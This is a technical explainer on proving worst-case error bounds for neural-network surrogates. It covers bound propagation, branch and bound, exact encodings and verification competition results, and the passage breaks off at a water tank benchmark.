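# Provable error bounds for neural-network surrogates: what can be guaranteed and what cannot

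## What does it mean to prove an error bound for a neural-network surrogate?

A neural-network surrogate N is a trained network that replaces a reference function f, such as a physics simulation, a set of equations, a large table or a bigger network. Engineers use N because it is faster, smaller or easier to analyze than f, but at most inputs x, N(x) differs somewhat from f(x). Proving an error bound means showing mathematically that this difference stays below a stated limit at every input in some region, including inputs at which nobody has compared the two.

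Fusion research supplies a typical case. Turbulence carries heat and particles out of the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic fusion device, and the most complete simulations of it need hours on a supercomputer for a single evaluation. A reduced model, TGLF, needs seconds, but simulating a whole device can take thousands of evaluations per time step. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TGLF-WINN*, used a dataset of about three million TGLF runs to train a network that maps 31 plasma parameters to four transport fluxes. In a procedure that adjusts the plasma profile until the fluxes balance the heating, the network finished in 20 seconds where TGLF took 15 minutes on 128 processor threads. (TGLF had still not converged after 1,000 iterations in either of the two test cases, so the comparison is a little unfair to both.)

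Some surrogates are built to save memory rather than time. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses its advice from a table of scores that takes up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) replaced the table with a 2.4 MB network. Their first version ran 50 times slower than the table, and they recovered the lost speed only by splitting the network into 45 small ones.

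Other users want a function that is easier to analyze. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) replaces nonlinear equations of motion with networks built from linear pieces, because the tools that check whether a system can reach a dangerous state work well on linear pieces. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) does the same for larger systems. It also shrinks a network of 4,205,571 parameters to one of 66,947, using the larger network as the reference.

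The case for a guarantee is strongest when a surrogate is used to make a decision. *Verification of Neural Network Surrogates* (Haddad, Bynum and colleagues) studies surrogates inside optimization problems such as reactor design. An optimizer moves toward the inputs with the best predicted result, and some of those inputs may look good only because the surrogate is wrong there. The optimizer can then choose one of them as the design, even if such inputs are so rare that a random test would almost never find them.

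Most verification methods assume a particular class of networks, typically ReLU networks, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A feed-forward ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and replaces every negative entry with zero:

yᵢ = max(0, Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

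The last layer multiplies and adds but keeps negative values. Once training has set the weights and biases, N is a fixed, explicit function. At a given input, each hidden unit is either off (its output is zero) or on (its value passes through unchanged). As long as no unit switches, the output changes linearly with the input, so the graph of N consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. For example, two hidden units can compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|, which has two pieces and one crease.

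### Worst-case error and mean error

The quantity to bound is the worst-case error over a set of inputs X, the domain:

sup over x in X of |f(x) − N(x)|

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no error in X exceeds. If f is continuous and X is closed and bounded, it is simply the largest error. The mean squared error, which training usually lowers, is a different quantity. It takes M sampled inputs x₁, …, x_M and averages the squared differences:

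(1/M) × the sum over i of (f(xᵢ) − N(xᵢ))²

An invented example shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose that a valve setting x between 0 and 1 determines a temperature f(x) = 20 + 5x, and that the surrogate is

N(x) = 20 + 5 max(0, x) + 100,000 max(0, x − 0.5002) − 200,000 max(0, x − 0.5003) + 100,000 max(0, x − 0.5004).

This is a ReLU network with four hidden units. It agrees with f exactly, except between 0.5002 and 0.5004, where its output rises to 10 degrees above the correct value and falls back. The mean squared error over the whole interval is about 0.0067, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.08 degrees, but the worst-case error is 10 degrees. A test on 1,001 evenly spaced settings (0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on) misses the spike, so the measured error is exactly zero. A test on 1,000 random settings misses it about four times in five.

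Training is unlikely to produce slopes of 100,000, but less extreme cases are fairly common. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) shows a conventionally trained network whose largest error is nearly 70 times its mean error. Adding the largest sampled error to the training objective helps, and Mathiesen and colleagues do this with a small weight, but the maximum is still taken only over the inputs in the batch.

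A mean error depends on the distribution of inputs, so a mean measured on a test set can become worthless when the surrogate is used on a different mix of inputs. A worst-case bound of ε holds at every input in the domain, so the mean absolute error is at most ε under any distribution on that domain. A mean error does not give a worst-case bound unless one also knows something about how fast the error can change between inputs.

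### What has to be fixed first

Mathiesen and colleagues define the claim that their method proves in a single line:

for all x in X: ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε

An error bound for a neural-network surrogate states that the network is within a tolerance ε of a reference function f on a domain X, measured in a norm ‖·‖. There is nothing to prove until f, X, the norm and ε are all specified, and each choice affects how useful the proof is.

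An error bound is relative to a reference function, which may not be the system of interest. A bound against TGLF would limit the network's error relative to TGLF, not the plasma, and Cao and colleagues point out that their network inherits TGLF's weaknesses near the center of the device. Similarly, a bound on the difference between a small network and a large one doesn't show how well the large one matches the system it was trained on. If the first difference is at most ε₁ and a second bound limits the large network's error to ε₂, then by the triangle inequality the small network's total error is at most ε₁ + ε₂.

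For ACAS Xu, f can reasonably be defined either at the table's grid points alone or across the whole input space, and the two choices lead to different bounds. The table holds scores at 120 million grid points, and in flight the system uses the score at the nearest one, which makes f a step function if it is defined everywhere. Julian and colleagues measured the network's error only at the grid points. They consider the network's smooth output between those points an improvement on the table, and credit it with avoiding some near-collisions in simulation. Measuring error against the step function would count that improvement as error.

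The domain has to be bounded. A ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so far enough out in any direction it becomes linear, and its error on a curved function such as x² grows without limit. A convenient choice of domain is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, but a box can include many unrealistic inputs. When Cao and colleagues sampled the 31-dimensional input box, they got combinations of gradients that no real plasma would show, as well as runs in which TGLF's own solver had settled on poor solutions. They filtered out the extreme cases before training. A bound over the full box would have to cover those cases too, while limiting the bound to realistic plasmas would first require an exact description of which plasmas are realistic.

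A norm combines several output errors into one number. The L∞ norm, which Mathiesen and colleagues use, takes the largest error. The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the sum of squares, which for m outputs can be up to √m times as large. The scale used for the outputs usually matters more than the choice of norm. Cao and colleagues report their accuracy on a logarithmic scale because the fluxes vary so much in size. A limit on the difference of logarithms roughly limits the percentage error. A limit on the absolute error in the fluxes might be strict for a large flux but useless for a small one.

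The application may dictate the tolerance, or the user may start from the largest error seen in training. Abate and colleagues sometimes do the latter, setting the tolerance somewhat above the largest sampled error so that the proof is more likely to succeed. The proved tolerance is an upper limit, and the true worst-case error may be well below it. Whether a tolerance is small enough depends on the size of the outputs and the needs of whatever uses them, so the ε = 0.6 that Mathiesen and colleagues used to check their compressed network can't be judged on its own.

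Sometimes a list of intervals is enough to state the bound, with the reference function, the domain and the tolerance all implicit in the endpoints. One benchmark in the annual competition for verifiers, the programs that try to prove such statements, concerns learned database indexes, which are networks that predict where a record sits in sorted data. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the specification, which pairs intervals of inputs with intervals of outputs. The verifier must show that the network maps every input in an interval into the matching output interval.

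### Existence theorems

Universal approximation theorems, which go back to work by George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik around 1990, state that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any ε above zero, some network has a worst-case error of at most ε over that region. The theorems only establish that such a network exists, so a user can't use them to determine whether a particular trained network is that accurate.

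*Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the universal approximation theorem for functions of one variable. The proof constructs the network explicitly. It divides the interval into a fine grid, places a steep S-shaped step at each grid point, and sets the height of each step to the change in f since the previous point. The sum is a smoothed staircase that follows f. The theorem does bound the error of this particular network, because the weights come directly from values of f. However, the construction can use far more hidden units than necessary. To match f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 to within 0.01, the proof's formula gives about a thousand hidden units, while a ReLU network needs one. Bryant and colleagues remark that f can therefore be "learned" by such a network, which seems too strong a claim because the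 proof involves no training.

Universal approximation theorems show that a class of networks contains a good approximation, but they don't guarantee that training will find it or that the trained network will work on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, treats these as three separate questions. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) studies the gap between the approximation that is possible in theory and the one that can be computed from the available samples.

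Proving a bound for a trained network avoids this problem, because the proof does not depend on how the weights were obtained or whether the training had any theoretical justification. Abate and colleagues cite universal approximation for the claim that a suitable network exists, but they check the trained network with a separate program.

### Sound, complete, counterexample

The claim "the error is at most ε everywhere" is false exactly when the error exceeds ε for at least one x in the domain. Such an x is called a counterexample. In the valve example with a tolerance of 1 degree, x = 0.5003 is a counterexample.

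A verifier can return one of three results: proved, refuted by a counterexample, or unknown. It is sound if it never declares a false statement proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Useful sound verifiers typically calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain all the network's true outputs over a whole region of inputs. This range may be too wide to prove a true bound. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, describes this as a "don't know" state. The user then cannot tell whether the bound is false or the method is too coarse to prove it.

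A complete verifier, given enough time, always either proves the statement or finds a counterexample. Szász and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which a verifier is complete if it returns "true" for every true statement. They observe that a plain search for bad inputs then qualifies if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, since a true statement has no bad inputs to find. Such a search is ordinary testing, and it is unsound because it would also return "true" for a surrogate whose one spike it missed. It is also not complete under the stricter definition.

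An outsider can check a counterexample more easily than a report of "proved". Checking a counterexample means evaluating f and N at a single input and comparing the results, which takes an instant when f is a formula but could take hours when f is a full turbulence simulation. A report of "proved" covers infinitely many inputs, so it can't be checked this way. The rules that Ladner and colleagues set out reflect this difference by requiring a verifier that reports a violation to produce the input when another verifier disagrees. A correct result of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong result loses 150.

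### What one knows about f

The choice of method depends mostly on what is known about f, since the network is always fully known. *Guaranteed approximation error estimation of neural networks and model modification* (2022) offers two methods for estimating the worst-case error of a trained network over a whole input set, each for different prior information about the original system.

In the best case, f has an explicit description, such as a formula, equations of motion, or a larger network whose weights are available. One can then calculate bounds on both f and N over a whole region and compare them.

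Often f is known only through samples, either measurements or runs of a simulator too complicated to analyze. TGLF is a computer program, so its f is explicit in principle, but in practice users run it and record the results. Samples alone prove nothing about the inputs between them, where, as Berner and colleagues write, the function "can take arbitrary values". Any bound therefore needs an added assumption, such as a limit on how fast f can change. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that the unknown f belongs to a class of admissible functions and requires the bound to hold for every function in the class that fits the data. If the real f is outside the class, the bound may be false even though the proof is valid.

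Sometimes we have no values of f, only an equation that f solves. For example, the heat equation may be the only reference for a network that predicts how heat spreads through a metal plate. We can't subtract N from an unknown solution, but we can substitute N into the equation and measure the residual, the amount by which the equation fails to hold at each point. Whether a small residual implies a small error depends on the equation, and we must prove that it does before a check of the residual can count as an error bound.

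## How can a program bound a network's output over a whole region?

Most proofs of an error bound need a guaranteed range for N over a whole region, which sample points can't provide. A verifier computes this range by passing the whole region through the network at once. Methods for doing this vary from fast ones that give loose bounds to slow ones that give exact bounds.

A network with two hidden units is enough to compare them. Writing ReLU(z) for max(0, z), take

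N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

on the interval [0, 2]. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the true range is [0, 1].

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation replaces every number in the network with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, the program uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. For the lower limit it does the reverse. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this with W⁺ for the positive entries of the weight matrix and W⁻ for the negative ones:

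l_y = W⁺ l_x + W⁻ u_x + b

u_y = W⁺ u_x + W⁻ l_x + b

ReLU never decreases, so the program can simply apply it to both limits.

In the example, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. The value x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. The range [−1, 2] is correct but three times as wide as the true range. An output of −1 would require x = 0 in the first unit and x = 2 in the second, which is impossible because both units receive the same x, but the interval calculation doesn't account for this.

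This loss builds up with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds inside a network with intervals to save communication between processors. The final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six layers.

Splitting the region into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but slowly. On a piece of [1, 2] of width w, interval arithmetic bounds N between 1 − w and 1 + w, so proving N ≤ 1.01 on all of [1, 2] takes 100 pieces. N ≤ 1 is also true on [1, 2], but this method cannot prove it with any finite number of pieces.

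### Linear bounds

CROWN, the best-known linear method, keeps track of how each unit depends on x. It encloses the output of every unit between two straight lines, then works backward from the network's output to its input, substituting one layer at a time. This gives one linear function of x that lies above N everywhere in the region and another that lies below it. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which one.

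A unit that stays on, or stays off, throughout the region is already linear and needs no approximation. The others are called unstable: their input z has a range [l, u] with l below zero and u above it. The upper line for such a unit joins the two ends of the ReLU curve:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower line is αz, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.

On [0, 2] the first unit of the example is always on, so it equals x. The second is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1. Its upper line is x/2 and its lower line is α(x − 1). Since N subtracts the second unit, the lower bound on N uses the upper line:

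N(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0

The upper bound on N uses the lower line:

N(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1) ≤ 2 − α

A flat lower line (α = 0) therefore gives the range [0, 2], while α = 1 gives [0, 1], which is exact.

The best slope is hard to choose by looking at one unit. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026), most methods pick the lines that enclose the smallest area. In the example the area is 1 for every α, so this rule can't separate the best slope from the worst. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient descent on the final bound. Here the bound 2 − α falls as α rises, so the descent ends at α = 1. Every slope along the way gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) keep separate slopes for the upper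 and lower bounds, since the slope that tightens one may loosen the other.

The best slope also depends on which quantity is being bounded. Suppose N is a surrogate for the linear function f(x) = x/2. Bounding N and f separately gives [0, 1] for each, which bounds the error N(x) − f(x) only to [−1, 1]. A verifier can get a tighter bound by treating the subtraction as one more layer of the network. With α = 1/2, the upper bound on the error becomes x − (x − 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and the lower bound is x − x/2 − x/2 = 0. The range [0, 1/2] is exact, while the slope that was best for N alone would have given [0, 1]. A nonlinear f needs further steps because it cannot be written as a linear layer.

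A general solver for linear programs, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, could also compute a bound from the lines. Kern and colleagues note that backward substitution gives the same bound under mild conditions and is much faster. The running time of backward substitution still grows with the square of the number of layers, because the lines for each unit depend on the range of its input, and computing those ranges takes a separate backward pass for each layer.

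Networks that model physical systems often use smooth units such as tanh. Kern and colleagues bound these units from above by taking a line of slope m and shifting it up until it lies above the curve. The shift needed is the largest value of tanh(z) − mz on the range of z, which occurs either at an end of the range or where the curve has slope m. For tanh on [−1, 1] with m = 1/2, a shift of 0.267 is enough. On various smooth functions, the method verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing tools.

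Even the best slopes can leave a gap. If the domain of the example grows to [−1, 2], the true range is still [0, 1], but now both units are unstable. The upper line for the first unit is 2(x + 1)/3, so

N(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1)

The right-hand side equals 2α at x = −1 and 2 − α at x = 2. The larger of these values is smallest when α = 2/3, which gives an upper bound of 4/3. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of −1/3. α-CROWN therefore cannot determine whether N stays below 1.2. Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound but incomplete.

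### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can divide the region and bound each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 1 makes the bounds exact, even with the flat lower line. On [0, 1] the second unit is off, so N(x) = x. On [1, 2] it is on, so N(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The same split also proves that N(x) ≤ 1 on the wider domain, because on [−1, 1] only the first unit is unstable, and its upper line, (x + 1)/2, never exceeds 1.

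Branch and bound repeats this step. The program discards every part on which the bound proves the claim, looks for counterexamples in the others, and splits whatever remains. It can split the input box, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. It can also split on the state of a unit, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Splitting on units makes the method complete for ReLU networks, given exact arithmetic and enough time, because the number of units is finite and, once each has a definite state, N is linear and the program can find its exact maximum. Smooth units never become exactly linear, so splitting only narrows the gap between the bound and the true maximum, and a claim that holds with no margin may stay undecided.

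In a deep network, the inputs that switch a given unit off don't usually form a box, so the program needs another way to use that information. β-CROWN adds it to the bound with a multiplier. Suppose the program assumes that the second unit of the example is off but keeps the whole box [0, 2]. Then N(x) = x, and the box alone gives N ≤ 2. But the unit is off only if x − 1 ≤ 0, so for any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x − 1) can only raise the right-hand side:

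N(x) ≤ x − β(x − 1)

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 1, which is exact. β-CROWN uses gradient descent to find good multipliers and slopes together, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for every part. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this lets a graphics processor (GPU) bound thousands of parts at once.

A verifier of this kind answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether N ever exceeds 1.5, but users often want the worst-case value itself. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, bound it by binary search. If the verifier proves a limit, they try a smaller one, and if it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, they try a larger one. The final upper limit is therefore always proved, but timeouts may leave it well above the true worst case.

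### Exact encodings

The older complete methods translate the whole network into a problem for an existing kind of solver. In a mixed-integer program, most variables are ordinary numbers and some must be integers. Giraud and colleagues describe the usual encoding, which gives each unstable unit a variable b that is either 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input, with range [l, u], and h is its output, the constraints are

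h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ub, h ≤ z − l(1 − b)

For the second unit of the example, b = 0 forces h = 0 and x ≤ 1, while b = 1 forces h = x − 1 and x ≥ 1. These are exactly the unit's two states, so maximizing and minimizing x − h gives the exact range [0, 1].

A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting each b take fractional values, then fixes the variables at 0 or 1 one at a time. This is branch and bound again, with a linear program in place of bound propagation. The method is complete, but every unstable unit adds a binary variable, and Giraud and colleagues report that it scales poorly. They also find that adding the nonlinear physics of a power grid often makes the problem intractable. The method is still useful for small networks, and the α,β-CROWN verifier, which combines the methods above, switches to it for some of them.

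*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLU. The solver gives each unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first doesn't require the pair to satisfy ReLU. Suppose we ask whether N can reach 1.5 on [0, 2]. Simplex might propose x = 2 with an output of 0 from the second unit, so that N = 2. This satisfies the linear constraints, but the unit's input is 1, so its output should also be 1. Correcting the output lowers N to 1, below the required 1.5. If such repairs keep failing, the solver considers separately the cases where the unit is on and off. With the unit on, N = 1, and with it off, N = x ≤ 1. Neither case reaches 1.5, so the solver has proved that N stays below 1.5 on [0, 2].

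Reluplex is complete, and so is its successor, Marabou, when it can split as often as necessary. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, Marabou 2.0 tries to reduce the total disagreement across all units instead of repairing the disagreements one by one.

### What NP-completeness means for a given network

Katz and colleagues also stated that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies one set of linear constraints while the network's output for that input satisfies another. Searching for a counterexample to an error bound is one example. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the NP-completeness proof.

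A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The original proof used the input itself as the certificate, but did not show that a suitable input could always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of units that are on. Given this list, the network is linear, and a linear program can check whether a suitable input exists. Their argument also implies that every "yes" answer has a suitable short input.

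NP-completeness also requires the problem to be at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. Each clause of the puzzle demands that at least one of three statements be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. The sum over all clauses reaches the number of clauses only if every clause holds, so finding out whether the network can output that number solves the puzzle. The network also needs units that rule out fractional inputs, because three inputs of 1/3 would satisfy the clause as well. The original proof had a flaw at this step too.

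Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every such question in time polynomial in the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. The difficulty comes from ReLU, since *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that the problem reduces to linear programming when every unit is linear.

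However, the theorem covers the worst case over all networks, so it does not show that any particular network is hard. A network with n units has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, but within a given region many units may never switch. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit. The theorem does not apply to incomplete methods, which are fast on every network because they may return "unknown".

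The record on ACAS Xu shows how far practice can be from the worst case. Its networks have 300 units each, and hence up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. The first attempts to verify the standard set of properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per property, and three tools settled all 186. The competition even included 100 random 3-SAT puzzles in the form of ReLU networks, and four tools solved every one. (With at most 100 variables, these puzzles would be easy for an ordinary 3-SAT solver.)

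### The same function in a different network

How tight a bound is depends on how the network computes its function, as well as on the function itself. The example can also be written as

N(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

which has the same output for every x. On [0, 2], plain intervals now give [0, 2] for ReLU(x), [−1, 1] for 1 − ReLU(x), [0, 1] after the outer ReLU, and finally [0, 1] for N. This is the exact range, without any lines or splitting.

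In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network for which interval propagation gives nearly the exact range of f on every box in the region. For any δ > 0, the network can be chosen so that whenever the range of f on a box is [l, u], the computed interval contains [l + δ, u − δ] and lies inside [l − δ, u + δ]. When the box is a single point, this is the ordinary universal approximation theorem.

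The proof cuts the graph of f into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each slice from bumps placed on a fine grid. Each network ends in the clipping operation 1 − ReLU(1 − z), which the rewritten example also uses. Clipping keeps the interval for each slice from growing beyond the slice's height. On any box, only a few slices contribute looseness, so the total error is small.

The theorem doesn't help with an already trained network, because it shows only that some other network has tight intervals. Using the construction to turn the trained network into an equivalent that is easier to bound would require knowing on which boxes the function stays above each slice. That is the kind of question the verifier was supposed to answer. Baader and colleagues give no training method and leave open how large the network has to be.

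Developers can make a network easier to bound while they train it. Giraud and colleagues added CROWN's bounds on the worst-case violations of grid limits to the training objective. In networks that predict generator settings, this lowered the proved worst-case violation of the generators' power limits by at least 55%. A program called Relusplitter makes networks harder to bound by rewriting them so that more of their units are unstable, without changing their outputs. One set of tests in the 2026 competition includes networks rewritten this way. The two leading tools still settled all 120 cases, but others settled fewer than half.

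### How large the networks are

The main track of the 2026 competition had 467 networks and 3,373 claims to prove or refute. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 claims, or 94%. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. Several of the test sets resemble surrogate problems, and the table compares them with two sets of image classifiers. The last column shows how many claims α,β-CROWN settled.

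| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Database indexes and other system software | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Power-flow surrogates | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Aircraft-taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
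| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The claims in the taxiing set are the closest to error bounds in the sense used here. They are that a network stays within a stated margin of a linear model on each part of its domain, and nine tools settled all 60. The quadrotor set includes a small ReLU network that replaces the equations of motion. Only two tools settled more than nine of the 80 claims in this set, even though it has the fewest parameters in the table.

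The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every claim about it. VGG-16 was easier partly because some of its claims let only a single pixel vary. Another reason is that transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. One tool, ACT, received credit for all 200 transformer claims, but this result deserves some caution. The organizers of that set had removed most claims with known counterexamples, so a false "proved" would probably have gone unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

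Some convolutional networks remain difficult to verify even though they were trained to be verifiable. In trial runs for one test set, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 claims about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. Sixty of the claims were then chosen for the competition, including 36 that had timed out or taken more than 100 seconds, and the best tool settled 38 of the 60.

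The size of the region also matters. Claims about image classifiers usually concern small changes to one image, such as changing each pixel's brightness by 1/255, whereas a surrogate needs a bound over its whole domain. Giraud and colleagues obtained such bounds for models of power grids with up to 793 nodes and 503 separate loads. Their neural networks were small, with three hidden layers of at most 250 units.

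For wide networks, memory may become the limit before running time does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, which took about 27 GB of GPU memory. Dividing the work between two GPUs halved the memory used on each. For deeper networks they preferred to divide only the stored weights, which left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39%. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes used most of the memory, so dividing the weights helped less.

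These methods cannot yet bound the output of language models, except in a weaker sense. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds on the next word predicted by GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, for very small changes to its internal representation of the text. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of the samples. It relies on a safety factor of 2, which the researchers checked by sampling but did not prove, so the certificates are not sound in the sense used here.

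## How is the error bounded when the reference function is known as a formula?

When f is a formula, a program can settle an error bound by calculation alone, without samples or simulations. It has to answer one question:

is there an x in X with |f(x) − N(x)| > ε?

If no such x exists, the bound holds. The verifiers described so far can handle N, so most of the difficulty comes from f, which may contain square roots, sines or products of several inputs.

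### Training against a solver

Abate and colleagues check the bound with dReal, an SMT solver that accepts polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions. Their reference functions are equations of motion, so x is the state of a system and f(x) is the rate at which the state changes. The formula given to dReal describes N unit by unit and requires x to lie in X and the error at x to exceed ε. dReal narrows the range of each variable with interval arithmetic and splits a range when it can't narrow it further. If it reports that the formula has no solution, the bound is proved. If it reports a solution, the error there may not exceed ε, because dReal allows the formula to be off by a small numerical amount, so one should still evaluate f and N at that point.

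Training also uses the solver. A learner first trains N by gradient descent on a finite set of sampled states, until the error at every sample is below a target or the training loss is low enough. dReal then searches the whole domain for a counterexample. If it finds one, the program adds that state and extra samples from nearby to the training set, then trains again. If it finds none, the loop ends with a network and a proved bound. In the valve example, a solver would return a setting inside the spike, and the next round of training would include that setting and others near it.

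The loop is not guaranteed to end, since the network may be too small to reach the target error. Abate and colleagues tested this on a system containing the sine of an exponential, starting from a target error of 0.5 and allowing 300 seconds. A network with 10 hidden units reached the target in five of ten runs. One with 20 units reached it in nine, and one with two layers of 20 units reached it in all ten.

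Training also has an advantage over the usual way of simplifying f, which is to cut the domain into equal triangles and interpolate linearly on each. For a jet-engine model with two inputs, eight triangles gave a proved error bound of 1.33, while networks with about nine linear pieces averaged 0.11. With 128 triangles the bound fell to 0.083, while networks with about 61 pieces averaged 0.058. The comparison slightly favors the networks, because the bound for the triangles comes from a general formula based on second derivatives rather than from a solver. A follow-up, *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023), adds piecewise-constant networks, which are easier to analyze, and nonlinear networks, which are more precise.

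On the harder systems, most of the time went into the proof. The jet engine took 19 seconds of training and 194 seconds of solving, although the network had only 26 hidden units. The simplest system, a water tank, took 48 seconds of training and a thousandth of a second of solving. Abate and colleagues name the solver and the tool that analyzes the finished network as the two main limits on the size of the systems and networks they can handle.

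### A linear approximation with a proved remainder

Mathiesen and colleagues keep nonlinear arithmetic out of the solver. They divide the domain into boxes, and on each box they replace f with a linear function plus a range that covers whatever the linear function misses. For a box with center c, the first-order Taylor expansion is

f(x) = f(c) + J(c)(x − c) + r(x)

where J(c) is the matrix of first derivatives at c and r(x) is the remainder. If f is twice differentiable, the remainder of its j-th output has the form

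rⱼ(x) = ½ (x − c)ᵀ Hⱼ(ξ) (x − c)

where Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives and ξ is some point between c and x. We don't know ξ, but we don't need to. If the norm of Hⱼ is at most M everywhere in the box, then |rⱼ(x)| ≤ ½ M ‖x − c‖².

This bound can be loose, so the program works out tighter ranges for elementary functions and combines them. When a function is convex on the box, its tangent lies below it, so the remainder is never negative and is largest at one end of the box. For a composition such as h(g(x)), the program multiplies the remainder of g by the slope of h and adds the remainder of h. It can also use known limits, such as the fact that a sine never exceeds 1, to discard any part of the range that would put the sine above 1.

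Write Tⱼ(x) for the linear part and [R_min, R_max] for the range of the remainder. The program then asks Marabou two questions about each output:

is there an x in the box with Tⱼ(x) + R_max − Nⱼ(x) ≥ ε?

is there an x in the box with Nⱼ(x) − Tⱼ(x) − R_min ≥ ε?

The first question uses the highest value that fⱼ could have at x, and the second uses the lowest. Everything in the questions except the ReLU network is linear, so Marabou can decide both. If the answer to both is no, then |fⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x)| < ε throughout the box. If this is true for every output on every box, the bound holds in the L∞ norm on the whole domain.

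A "yes" does not by itself refute the bound, because Marabou may have found an x that satisfies the inequality only because of the allowance for the remainder. The program therefore evaluates f and N at x. If the error there exceeds ε, it records x as a counterexample. If not, it splits the box and tries again on each half, where the remainder is smaller.

The other reason to split a box is that its remainder range is too wide for the tolerance. Adding the two inequalities shows that both answers can be "no" only if R_max − R_min is less than 2ε. A box with a wider range would fail with any network, so running Marabou on it is pointless.

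To choose which side of the box to cut, the program moves a short distance from the center along each input in turn and measures how far f departs from its linear approximation. It considers the input with the largest departure first. Eventually it also cuts along inputs that matter only to the network, since Marabou may run faster on a smaller box. Several processors can work on the boxes in parallel because no box depends on the result for another.

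### The water tank

The simplest benchmark describes a tank with a constant inflow and an outflow that depends on the pressure. If x is the water level, its rate of change is

f(x) = 1.5 − √x

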